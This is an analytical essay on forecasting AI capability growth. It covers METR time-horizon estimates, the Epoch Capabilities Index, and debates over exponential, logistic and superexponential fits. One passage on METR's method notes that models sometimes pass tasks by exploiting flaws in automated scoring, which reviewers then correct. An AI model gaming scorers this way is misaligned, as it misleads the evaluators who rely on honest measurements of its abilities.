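*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* asks how to define the thing whose age is being measured, a problem that also arises with solar power. SolarPower Europe calls the fall in installations it expects in 2026 the first in more than 20 years, while the analytics firm GlobalData calls it the first since 2018, according to pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026). At the end of 2025 the run of growth was therefore either about 20 years old or about seven. This disagreement matters much more for long forecasts than for short ones. Choosing the later starting date lowers the chance of one more year of growth from 95% to 88%, and the chance of ten more years from 67% to 41%.

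The physicist Carlton Caves raises a deeper objection to Gott's argument in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He argues that a particular trend of known age doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of doubling that age, even though half of all trends in progress are in the first half of their lives. In 1999 he found six pet dogs that were more than ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, with odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets. Gott's rule also implies that a one-month-old baby has a 2.5% chance of dying within about a day.

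Gott predicted how long 44 New York plays would keep running, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within his 95% range. But that range was very wide, from 1/39 of a play's current age to 39 times that age. Ord explains how the rule can pass such a test and still fail with dogs. Its estimates are too high as often as they are too low across a whole population of all ages, but they can be badly wrong for an individual whose normal lifespan is known.

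Caves would use the rule only where nobody can identify a relevant time scale. For AI, candidates include how long investors can keep increasing their spending and how fast companies can build data centres. Alexander largely accepts this. He prefers a model of the causes to Lindy's law, and he asks sceptics who claim to have such a model to explain how it differs from existing forecasts. He aims his argument at people who expect the trend to stop soon but offer no model.

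It is also unclear whether trends have lifespans of the right kind. Nobody has collected a representative set of exponential trends and recorded when they ended, and Alexander himself wonders what the necessary probability distribution would mean for AI. Ord partly answers this doubt by distinguishing a Lindy effect that is a fact about a population, such as books or buildings, and can be checked, from one that describes what a person with almost no information should expect. Because the second kind doesn't depend on facts about a population, it can apply to AI without a collection of past trends, but Gott's success with plays is also hardly evidence for it.

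Gott's argument also assumes that people look at a trend at a random moment. They may instead notice it when it is most conspicuous, just as most people hear about a fad near its peak. That would make the formula too optimistic. The objection has some force, but people were already arguing about whether language models would keep improving in the days of GPT-3, before the present boom.

Finally, growth may use up the conditions that made it possible, so a trend may become more likely to break as it ages. Ord shows that this alone doesn't invalidate the rule. If nobody knows how large the risk is, each year that a trend survives is evidence that the risk was small, and this can outweigh the effect of ageing. For example, if the yearly risk rises in proportion to the trend's age, the probability that the trend continues is again the square of the usual one, which gives the AI trend a 40% chance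 of stopping or changing course within two years.

But the effect disappears if the risk rises exponentially, as it does for people in old age. This may matter for AI, because steady gains have so far required exponentially growing resources. If the risk of running short of money or chips grows in proportion to spending, it grows exponentially too. Lindy's law would then overestimate how long the trend will last, especially in forecasts of eight years or more.

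## Measured trends in what language models can do

The forecasts discussed so far start from the time horizon of the best models and the time that horizon takes to double. METR estimates both from the same tests, and both are uncertain enough to move a forecast by a year or more.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people, as described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its estimates. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, it would count as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or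 the times of the people who tested the task.

These people come to each task without background knowledge. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

The AI model then attempts every task six times. METR connects it to software that lets it run commands and see the results, and limits how long it can work. A program scores most of the work, so a model can sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR searches for such cases, and human reviewers correct the scores.

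Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to the length of the task. In the formula that Kwa and colleagues introduced, the probability that a model completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t))).

Here *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the probability is one half. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, going from one minute to two has the same effect in the formula as going from one hour to two.

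GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is an example. METR first put its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% time horizon at 25 minutes, figures that the forum user tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*. Going from the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon takes about 2.45 doublings of task length, and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, which makes β about 0.57. On this curve, GPT-5 would complete 98% of one-minute tasks, 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

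GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at a given task length therefore doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every task of that length. The time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

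Relying on an AI without checking its work requires a success rate much higher than 50%. GPT-5's curve implies a 99% time horizon of only about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% figures because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects time horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate, since its 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

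Over a few months, however, the trends in 50% and 80% time horizons can diverge. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, about twice GPT-5's, but an 80% time horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% figure showed almost no progress between the two models. Claude Mythos Preview then reached about 4 hours at 80% in early 2026, as Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Comparing two models released close together is therefore a poor guide to the rate of progress at either level.

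### From two seconds to sixteen hours

METR published version 1.0 of its estimates in March 2025 and replaced it with version 1.1 in January 2026. The table gives 50% time horizons, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Release | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | — |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | — |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
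| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes (28 to 94) | 60 minutes (32 to 106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 hours (0.8 to 2.8) | 2.0 hours (1.2 to 3.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours (1.1 to 4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 21) | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | — | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | — | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

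For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. Although the models were the same, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55% and the original GPT-4's fell by 35%. The ratio between the two time horizons rose from about 25 to about 61, so the change in tasks added more than one doubling to the measured progress between the two models.

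Time-horizon estimates can also depend on the software that runs the tests. When METR changed this software, it tested five models on the old tasks with both the old and new versions. GPT-4o's time horizon was 35% shorter with the new software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 34% longer. METR found that the software made a real difference for GPT-4o and o3, but most of the differences were small enough to be chance. An error of this size is about half a doubling, which matters little for a trend measured over seven years but a good deal for one measured over six months.

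The estimates are least certain for the best models, because METR needs enough tasks that a model cannot do to find the length at which it starts to fail more often than it succeeds. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by Ajeya Cotra of METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set of tasks as nearly saturated. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, only 5 of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, and it warned that measurements above that length were unreliable.

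The human completion times are also less reliable for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the others. If those estimates were all double the true times, the time horizons of the latest models would also be too long, while GPT-4's would hardly be affected, so the measured growth rate would be too high.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein on the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. Noise is a fair objection to claims about a few months, but it can't explain the long-run growth. Even 8.5 hours, the lower end of Claude Mythos Preview's interval, is almost 14 doublings above GPT-2's two seconds.

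### The November 2026 update

METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with a new set of tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow tenfold in a year.

The new tests include some tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and others that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. The update counts against the idea that growth had already stopped by late 2026 and that a lack of hard tasks had hidden this. The difficulty of the longest tasks is still uncertain. A company can time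 several programmers on a two-hour task in an afternoon, but timing them on a task of several weeks would cost a great deal.

METR's main series also covers a narrow range of work. In separate research, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A doubling time may therefore apply more widely than a claim like "AI can do 16-hour tasks", which is true only of well-specified technical tasks.

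### How the starting date changes the rate

METR calculates a doubling time by plotting the time horizons of record-setting models on a logarithmic scale and fitting a straight line. The slope depends heavily on the first year included in the fit.

| Models released since | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
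| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR rounds the figure of 196 days to seven months, although it is closer to six and a half. The figure is the same in both versions partly because METR reused its old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it could not easily rerun on the new system.

With the later starting dates, the doubling time is about three to four and a half months, and the November update's 3.6 months falls in the middle of that range. Compounded over three years, the rate since 2019 would multiply time horizons by about 48, the version 1.1 rate since 2023 by about 330, and the rate since 2024 by about 5,000.

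Estimates for a short period can change a lot within months. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt judged that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before. By January 2026, with a few more models, METR's figure for the whole period since the start of 2024 was 109 days even on the old tasks, shorter than Greenblatt's figure for either year. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes the new estimates as confirming a speed-up that METR had earlier suggested only tentatively, from six models.

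In version 1.0, the interval for the period since 2023 includes the slower rate of 196 days, so chance alone could explain the difference between that rate and 165 days. In version 1.1, the interval ends at 161 days, so the evidence for a speed-up looks stronger. But METR says the new tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different trend. A forecaster who prefers the faster rate is therefore partly assuming that the new tasks are the better guide.

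Both periods have good reasons behind them. A long record gives a more precise estimate if the rate is constant. By Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors, a four-year forecast based on two years of data has a typical error about 40% larger than one based on seven years. But the long record includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, which companies trained and tested very differently from today's models. If the rate changed in 2024, the older data make the forecast worse.

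Results from early 2026 favour the faster rate, although the intervals are too wide to rule out the slower one. Cotra notes that the long-run trend, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's roughly five hours, implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR's central estimate reached 12 hours in February and at least 16 in the spring. But the low end of Claude Opus 4.6's interval is 5 hours, which would mean no progress over Claude Opus 4.5.

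### The distance to a month and a year of work

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. These are 3.4 and 7 doublings away from a time horizon of 16 hours. The table shows how long reaching each would take at the November update's rate and at the traditional rate of one doubling every seven months, starting from either 16 hours or a newer figure of 35 hours.

| Starting time horizon | Target | Doublings | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
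|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (spring 2026) | Working month | 3.4 | 12 | 24 |
| 16 hours (spring 2026) | Working year | 7.0 | 25 | 49 |
| 35 hours (November 2026) | Working month | 2.3 | 8 | 16 |
| 35 hours (November 2026) | Working year | 5.8 | 21 | 41 |

Starting from Claude Mythos Preview, models would therefore reach a working month in the spring of 2027 at the faster rate or the spring of 2028 at the slower one. They would reach a working year in about May 2028 or May 2030, respectively.

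The uncertainty about the starting point matters almost as much for the nearer target. If Claude Mythos Preview's true time horizon was 8.5 hours, a working month was 4.3 doublings away, or 15 months at the faster rate. If it was 55 hours, only 1.6 doublings remained, which would take 6 months. The same uncertainty also moves the date for a working year by about 10 months, but that wait is much longer.

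The newer figure is an indirect estimate. According to Naam, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own capability index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long. If task length grows at the faster rate from 35 hours, the middle of that range, models would complete tasks that take a working month in about July 2027 and a working year in about August 2028, a few months later than the calculation from Claude Mythos Preview implies.

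The dates become later because going from 16 hours to 35 is only a little over one doubling, and it took about half a year or more, which is closer to the old rate than to the new one. This is poor evidence of a slowdown, though, because one figure is a lower limit from METR's tests and the other comes from a different index. A single unusually good model in the spring would also produce the same pattern. The comparison does show that starting a forecast from whichever model has just set a record can be misleading. If that model was ahead of the trend, or METR overestimated it, every date in the forecast will be too early.

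### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures progress without relying on how long tasks take people. Most benchmarks can compare only a limited range of models, because weak models score near zero and strong ones get nearly everything right. So Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a method that examiners developed to compare pupils who sat different tests.

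Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the mathematics for a similar index that covers only mathematical problems. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The model's ability is θ, the question's difficulty is *b*, and *a* describes how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If *a* is 1, a model two units above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, using models tested on both an easier and a harder benchmark to place the two on one scale.

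This is almost the same curve as METR's, with ability in place of the logarithm of the time horizon and difficulty in place of the logarithm of task length. The important difference is that METR bases difficulty on how long a task takes people, while Epoch AI infers it from how well AI models do. A task that is easy for people but hard for models therefore counts as difficult on the ECI. ECI points have no natural size, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

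The record rose by about 14 points a year from late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Several companies have contributed to this rise. GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. After that, the lead changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, the record rises about two points in seven weeks, so most new leaders were only slightly better than the last. A setback at one company would therefore not end the trend, but a problem affecting all of them could.

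Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made a larger jump in November 2026. It scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Epoch AI newsletter, 11 November 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that score within days. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names the two models as the index's leaders.

From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5.2, the record rose by 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 points a year. At 14 points a year it would have reached only about 168, so Claude Fable 5.2 arrived nearly six months earlier than that rate would predict. This calculation somewhat exaggerates the speed-up because it ends on a model that set the record by an unusually large margin.

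The index and METR's time horizons give similar rates. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, time horizons would double every 4.3 months, and at OpenAI's 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. Both doubling times are close to METR's recent figures and shorter than seven months. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be, because the rule comes from models METR had already tested. Both measures also give a lot of weight to programming and other technical problems whose answers a computer can check.

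### Whether progress on the index has sped up

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration by comparing eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain model, used it to predict scores over the next six months, then added another model and repeated the steps. The procedure measures how well each curve predicts later scores rather than how closely it fits past data.

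For models since 2023, two trend lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the data better than a single straight line. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI found the same pattern in METR's time horizons and in its own index of mathematical problems.

A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems and allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. However, WeirdML V2 had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did show acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, so they don't show whether models improved faster at other kinds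 of work.

Two straight lines imply that the rate changed once and has been steady since. But several curves that keep getting steeper predicted the scores almost as well. The data up to April 2026 are therefore much stronger evidence that progress had sped up since 2023 than that it will keep speeding up. This is a reason to use the faster rate in a forecast, but a superexponential forecast would need better evidence that the speed-up will continue.

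Progress may have sped up for a second time in October 2025. METR spent nearly three months inside Anthropic examining its data, including results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and that month, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. It also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Allowing for these problems, METR estimates that the true speed-up is between 1.3 and 3 times.

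In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule out reading the trend as a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate before or after it, though he grants that the public models alone allow that reading. Including the unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published report.

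A speed-up at one company can be larger than the speed-up in the best AI overall. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's public improvement came from catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind and then takes the lead must improve faster than the record does. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is only 17% above the 14 points that Epoch AI measured for the record, and even the 19 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 is about a third above it. The public record suggests a smaller acceleration than Anthropic's figures do, though it leaves out the strongest unreleased models.

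A forecaster also has to distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting change in rate. At 14 points a year, a one-off gain of five points brings every later score forward by about four months. If the rate doubles and stays there, every later score takes half as long to reach, so a level that was six years away is now three years away.

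## Exponential and S-shaped curves fitted to the same data

Forecasters can agree on how fast time horizons have grown and still disagree about whether the growth is exponential or S-shaped. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost the same as an exponential, but the two curves lead to very different forecasts.

### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

The logistic curve, the most common S-shaped curve, has a ceiling K, a growth rate r and an inflection point at time t₀:

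h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

Long before the inflection point, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1. Dropping the 1 leaves

h(t) ≈ K e^(−rt₀) × e^(rt),

which is an exponential. The ceiling and the inflection date appear only in the combination K e^(−rt₀), so early data can determine the combination but not the two separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later hardly changes the early part of the curve.

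A logistic curve is below the matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. It is 1% below at 1% of the ceiling and 10% below at 10%. At the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, it is half as high as the exponential, or one doubling behind.

The table shows the results of this rule for a model with a five-hour time horizon, about that of Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons are assumed to double every seven months while they are far below the ceiling.

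| Ceiling | Shortfall from an exponential so far | Time until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 25% | 11 months |
| 50 hours | 10% | 22 months |
| 500 hours | 1% | 46 months |
| 5,000 hours | 0.1% | 70 months |

According to a March 2026 note from METR on its modelling assumptions, the choice of tasks alone often makes a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. None of the shortfalls in the table is large enough to distinguish from that uncertainty. Even at the inflection point, a single model's result could not reliably show the bend, though results from several models in a row might.

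METR relies on this argument when it declines to forecast a plateau. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's original paper, reports that an exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation in time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues thought that, with only 12 frontier models, curves with more parameters would probably fit the noise. They wrote that without signs of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". METR also calls the logistic curve a "poor fit" on its website, which is misleading because a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fits as well as an exponential. The data cannot show how high the ceiling is, and for the same reason a good exponential fit is not evidence that there is no ceiling.

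### The Wharton paper

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025.

They do not state the curve's ceiling, but it must be twice the curve's height at the inflection point. The models released just before and after the inflection point, o3 and Grok 4, had time horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes, so the ceiling was between three and four hours.

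Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation of why growth had looked exponential. In their second model, a time horizon depends on two technologies that multiply each other:

time horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability).

Base ability comes mainly from training on large amounts of text, and reasoning ability comes from later training to work through problems step by step. Each follows its own logistic curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For models without reasoning training, the reasoning term is zero. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning ability. The first date is about two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. This model's forecasts were nearly the same as those of METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

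### Why a product of S-shaped curves can look exponential

A theorem in the paper covers the general case of k technologies that mature one after another. Total ability is the product

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα),

where x is time, σ is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and α, the time between one inflection point and the next, is at least 2.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The logarithm of each curve rises with a slope of about 1 until its inflection point, then flattens. Before the first inflection point, all k curves are rising, so total ability grows like e^(kx). Each inflection point then lowers the growth rate by about 1, and growth stops after the last one. With four technologies, the rate falls from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and then 0.

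Total ability therefore keeps growing well after the first technology has matured, and on a noisy chart the growth could look exponential. It isn't quite exponential, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because growth slows at every bend. In the example with four technologies, the doubling time is four times as long at the end as at the start.

AI time horizons grew faster after 2023. The theorem cannot account for this speed-up, because the percentage growth rate of a logistic curve always falls, and so does that of a product of logistic curves. The fitted model can, because its second factor, 1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability, equals 1 until the first reasoning models and then rises, adding to the growth from base ability. The theorem shows that a few maturing technologies can produce prolonged growth, but not that AI's growth came about this way.

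If it did, continued growth would require researchers to add new technologies before the last one matures. But the theorem fixes the number of technologies in advance, so a plateau must follow. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and leave it to experts in the field to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely.

### How good the fit was

Ge and colleagues report the mean squared error of each curve, evidently in squared minutes. Its square root gives a typical error in minutes.

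| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The comparison that makes the single logistic curve look much better than METR's exponential is unfair, as Ge and colleagues themselves say. They chose the logistic curve's parameters to minimise the squared error in minutes, which is the error being compared. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, so that being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. In squared minutes, predicting twice GPT-4's time horizon of 5.4 minutes adds 29 to the total, while predicting twice GPT-5's 137 minutes adds nearly 19,000, so the logistic fit depends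 almost entirely on the most recent models.

Fitting the curves to the logarithm of the time horizon suits these data better, because METR's uncertainty grows roughly in proportion to the horizon. The drawback is that GPT-2's two-second horizon then has as much influence on the fit as the latest model's result.

The last row of the table also suggests that the error scores are a poor guide. If the reasoning term is close to zero, the model with two exponentials becomes an ordinary exponential like METR's. Yet its mean squared error is more than eight times that of METR's curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the language models' success on individual tasks instead of to their time horizons.

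All these errors measure how well a curve fits the data it was fitted to. The single logistic curve has three parameters and METR's exponential has two, so the logistic had more freedom to follow the noise. Only three of the 15 models came out after the supposed inflection point. A better test fits the curve to earlier models and checks it against later ones. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on coding agents, uses this kind of check for an exponential trend but warns that the check cannot validate the future path.

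### What the next models showed

The next frontier model in METR's series had already passed the Wharton curve's ceiling of three to four hours when the paper appeared. Seven weeks earlier, on 19 December 2025, METR had published a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. But the 95% interval started at 1 hour 49 minutes, as *How to game the METR plot* notes, so this result alone could not rule out the curve.

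Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and METR first estimated its time horizon at 14.5 hours. In March METR corrected a mistake in its method. A penalty on steep curves had made every model's success rate appear to fall too gradually as tasks got longer, which inflated the 50% time horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent estimates by up to 20%, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 12 hours.

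METR's March note also shows how much that figure depends on other choices.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Original result | 14.5 hours |
| After the March correction | 12 hours |
| If it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5.3 hours |

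If the model had passed the few very easy tasks it failed, its 50% time horizon would have been shorter and its 80% time horizon almost twice as long. Those failures make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crosses 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one.

Task lengths are a source of error because METR can only estimate how long tasks take humans. Four fifths of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and when a task looks extremely long, error is often part of the reason. To estimate how this error affects the time horizon, METR added more random error to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. METR calls the results very uncertain.

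The Wharton curve also used METR's older set of tasks. GPT-5's time horizon was 55% longer on the new set, and raising the curve's ceiling by the same proportion gives about five to six hours. The lowest estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 falls in that range, so the curve was still barely defensible in February. It became very hard to defend after Claude Mythos Preview, which had a time horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval starting at 8.5. By November METR found time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, so placing the inflection point in June 2025 was a mistake.

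METR's long-run exponential was also too low. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated it to a working month in mid-2029. Counting back from there at one doubling every seven months gives about three hours for February 2026, or between four and five hours on the new tasks. The Wharton model of base and reasoning ability followed almost the same path at that time, so it was too low as well. The 2026 results are therefore evidence against a bend in 2025, but they do not confirm a constant rate since 2019. An exponential that became steeper around 2024 fits them best.

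### How much the failed forecast matters

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander treats the episode as a lesson for people who say that all exponentials eventually become S-shaped curves. He agrees that they do, but replies that the bend need not come when somebody happens to analyse the data. His criticism is fair as far as timing goes.

Ge and colleagues had said, however, that they did not intend a rigorous forecast. They wanted to "highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and they called continued exponential improvement plausible. The predicted plateau did not appear, but that does not refute their more modest claim that the existing exponential forecasts were fragile. Their own curve was fragile too, since a handful of new results overturned it.

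But the paper also makes the stronger claim that growth "is not exponential", and its version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The data available in February 2026 could not justify that conclusion, and later results were evidence against it.

### Curves that grow faster than an exponential

Superexponential forecasts have the same problem. If time horizons first double in seven months and each later doubling takes 10% less time, the first three doublings take 19 months instead of 21. METR's data are too noisy to reliably show a two-month difference. But even infinitely many of these shrinking doubling times add up to only 70 months, so the time horizon would become infinite in less than six years, whereas with ordinary exponential growth it would have doubled ten times.

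In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), the statistician Jonas Moss used METR's newer data, up to GPT-5.2, to estimate task difficulty and model ability together. Moss tried four curve shapes for how ability changes over time, and all four fitted the data about equally well. The table gives the average forecast of when models would have a 50% chance of completing tasks of each length, with 95% intervals in brackets. Moss takes the 125-year threshold from forecasts of fully automated coding.

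| Growth in time horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Superexponential, quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

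Apart from the curve that levels off, the choice of curve changes the projected date for tasks that take humans a month by less than a year. For tasks that take humans 125 years, it changes the date by about two and a half years. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a specific date, but the data did not change the initial guess about that date. The uncertainty intervals are too narrow because Moss treated the human completion times as exact.

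A METR researcher objected that some of these curves would fit poorly to results going back to 2019. When Moss added the older results, the four curves still fitted about equally well, though none captured the upward bend in 2024.

The best-known superexponential forecast comes from AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its chart showed a curve reaching an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of that year. When GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes in August, the forum user tdko called this strong evidence against the forecasting model. METR's highest measurement for 2025 was 32 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. That is almost three doublings below the chart's curve.

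One of the forecasters replied to tdko that the chart showed a simplified version of their model, and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the full one. The published curve was as wrong as the Wharton one, but in the opposite direction. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* later described this curve as an error, and found that 80% time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the full model. This is a good match, but it is weak evidence about whether growth is superexponential, because an exponential can match such a trajectory over so short a period.

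Claude Mythos Preview did reach an 80% time horizon of about four hours in the spring of 2026, only months after the date on the chart. AI Futures Project also found that coding progress in early 2026 was faster than it had expected. After Claude Mythos appeared, Todd reviewed the evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and thought it was too early to tell.

A temporary speed-up can look superexponential while it lasts. Kwa and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may have given a one-time boost, although they think it more likely to raise the growth rate. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies would by then be using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, so they could not keep increasing that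 share as quickly. METR's November update showed no slowdown yet.

An AGI with an infinite time horizon would require superexponential growth at some point, but that is not evidence that such growth has begun.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps in difficulty

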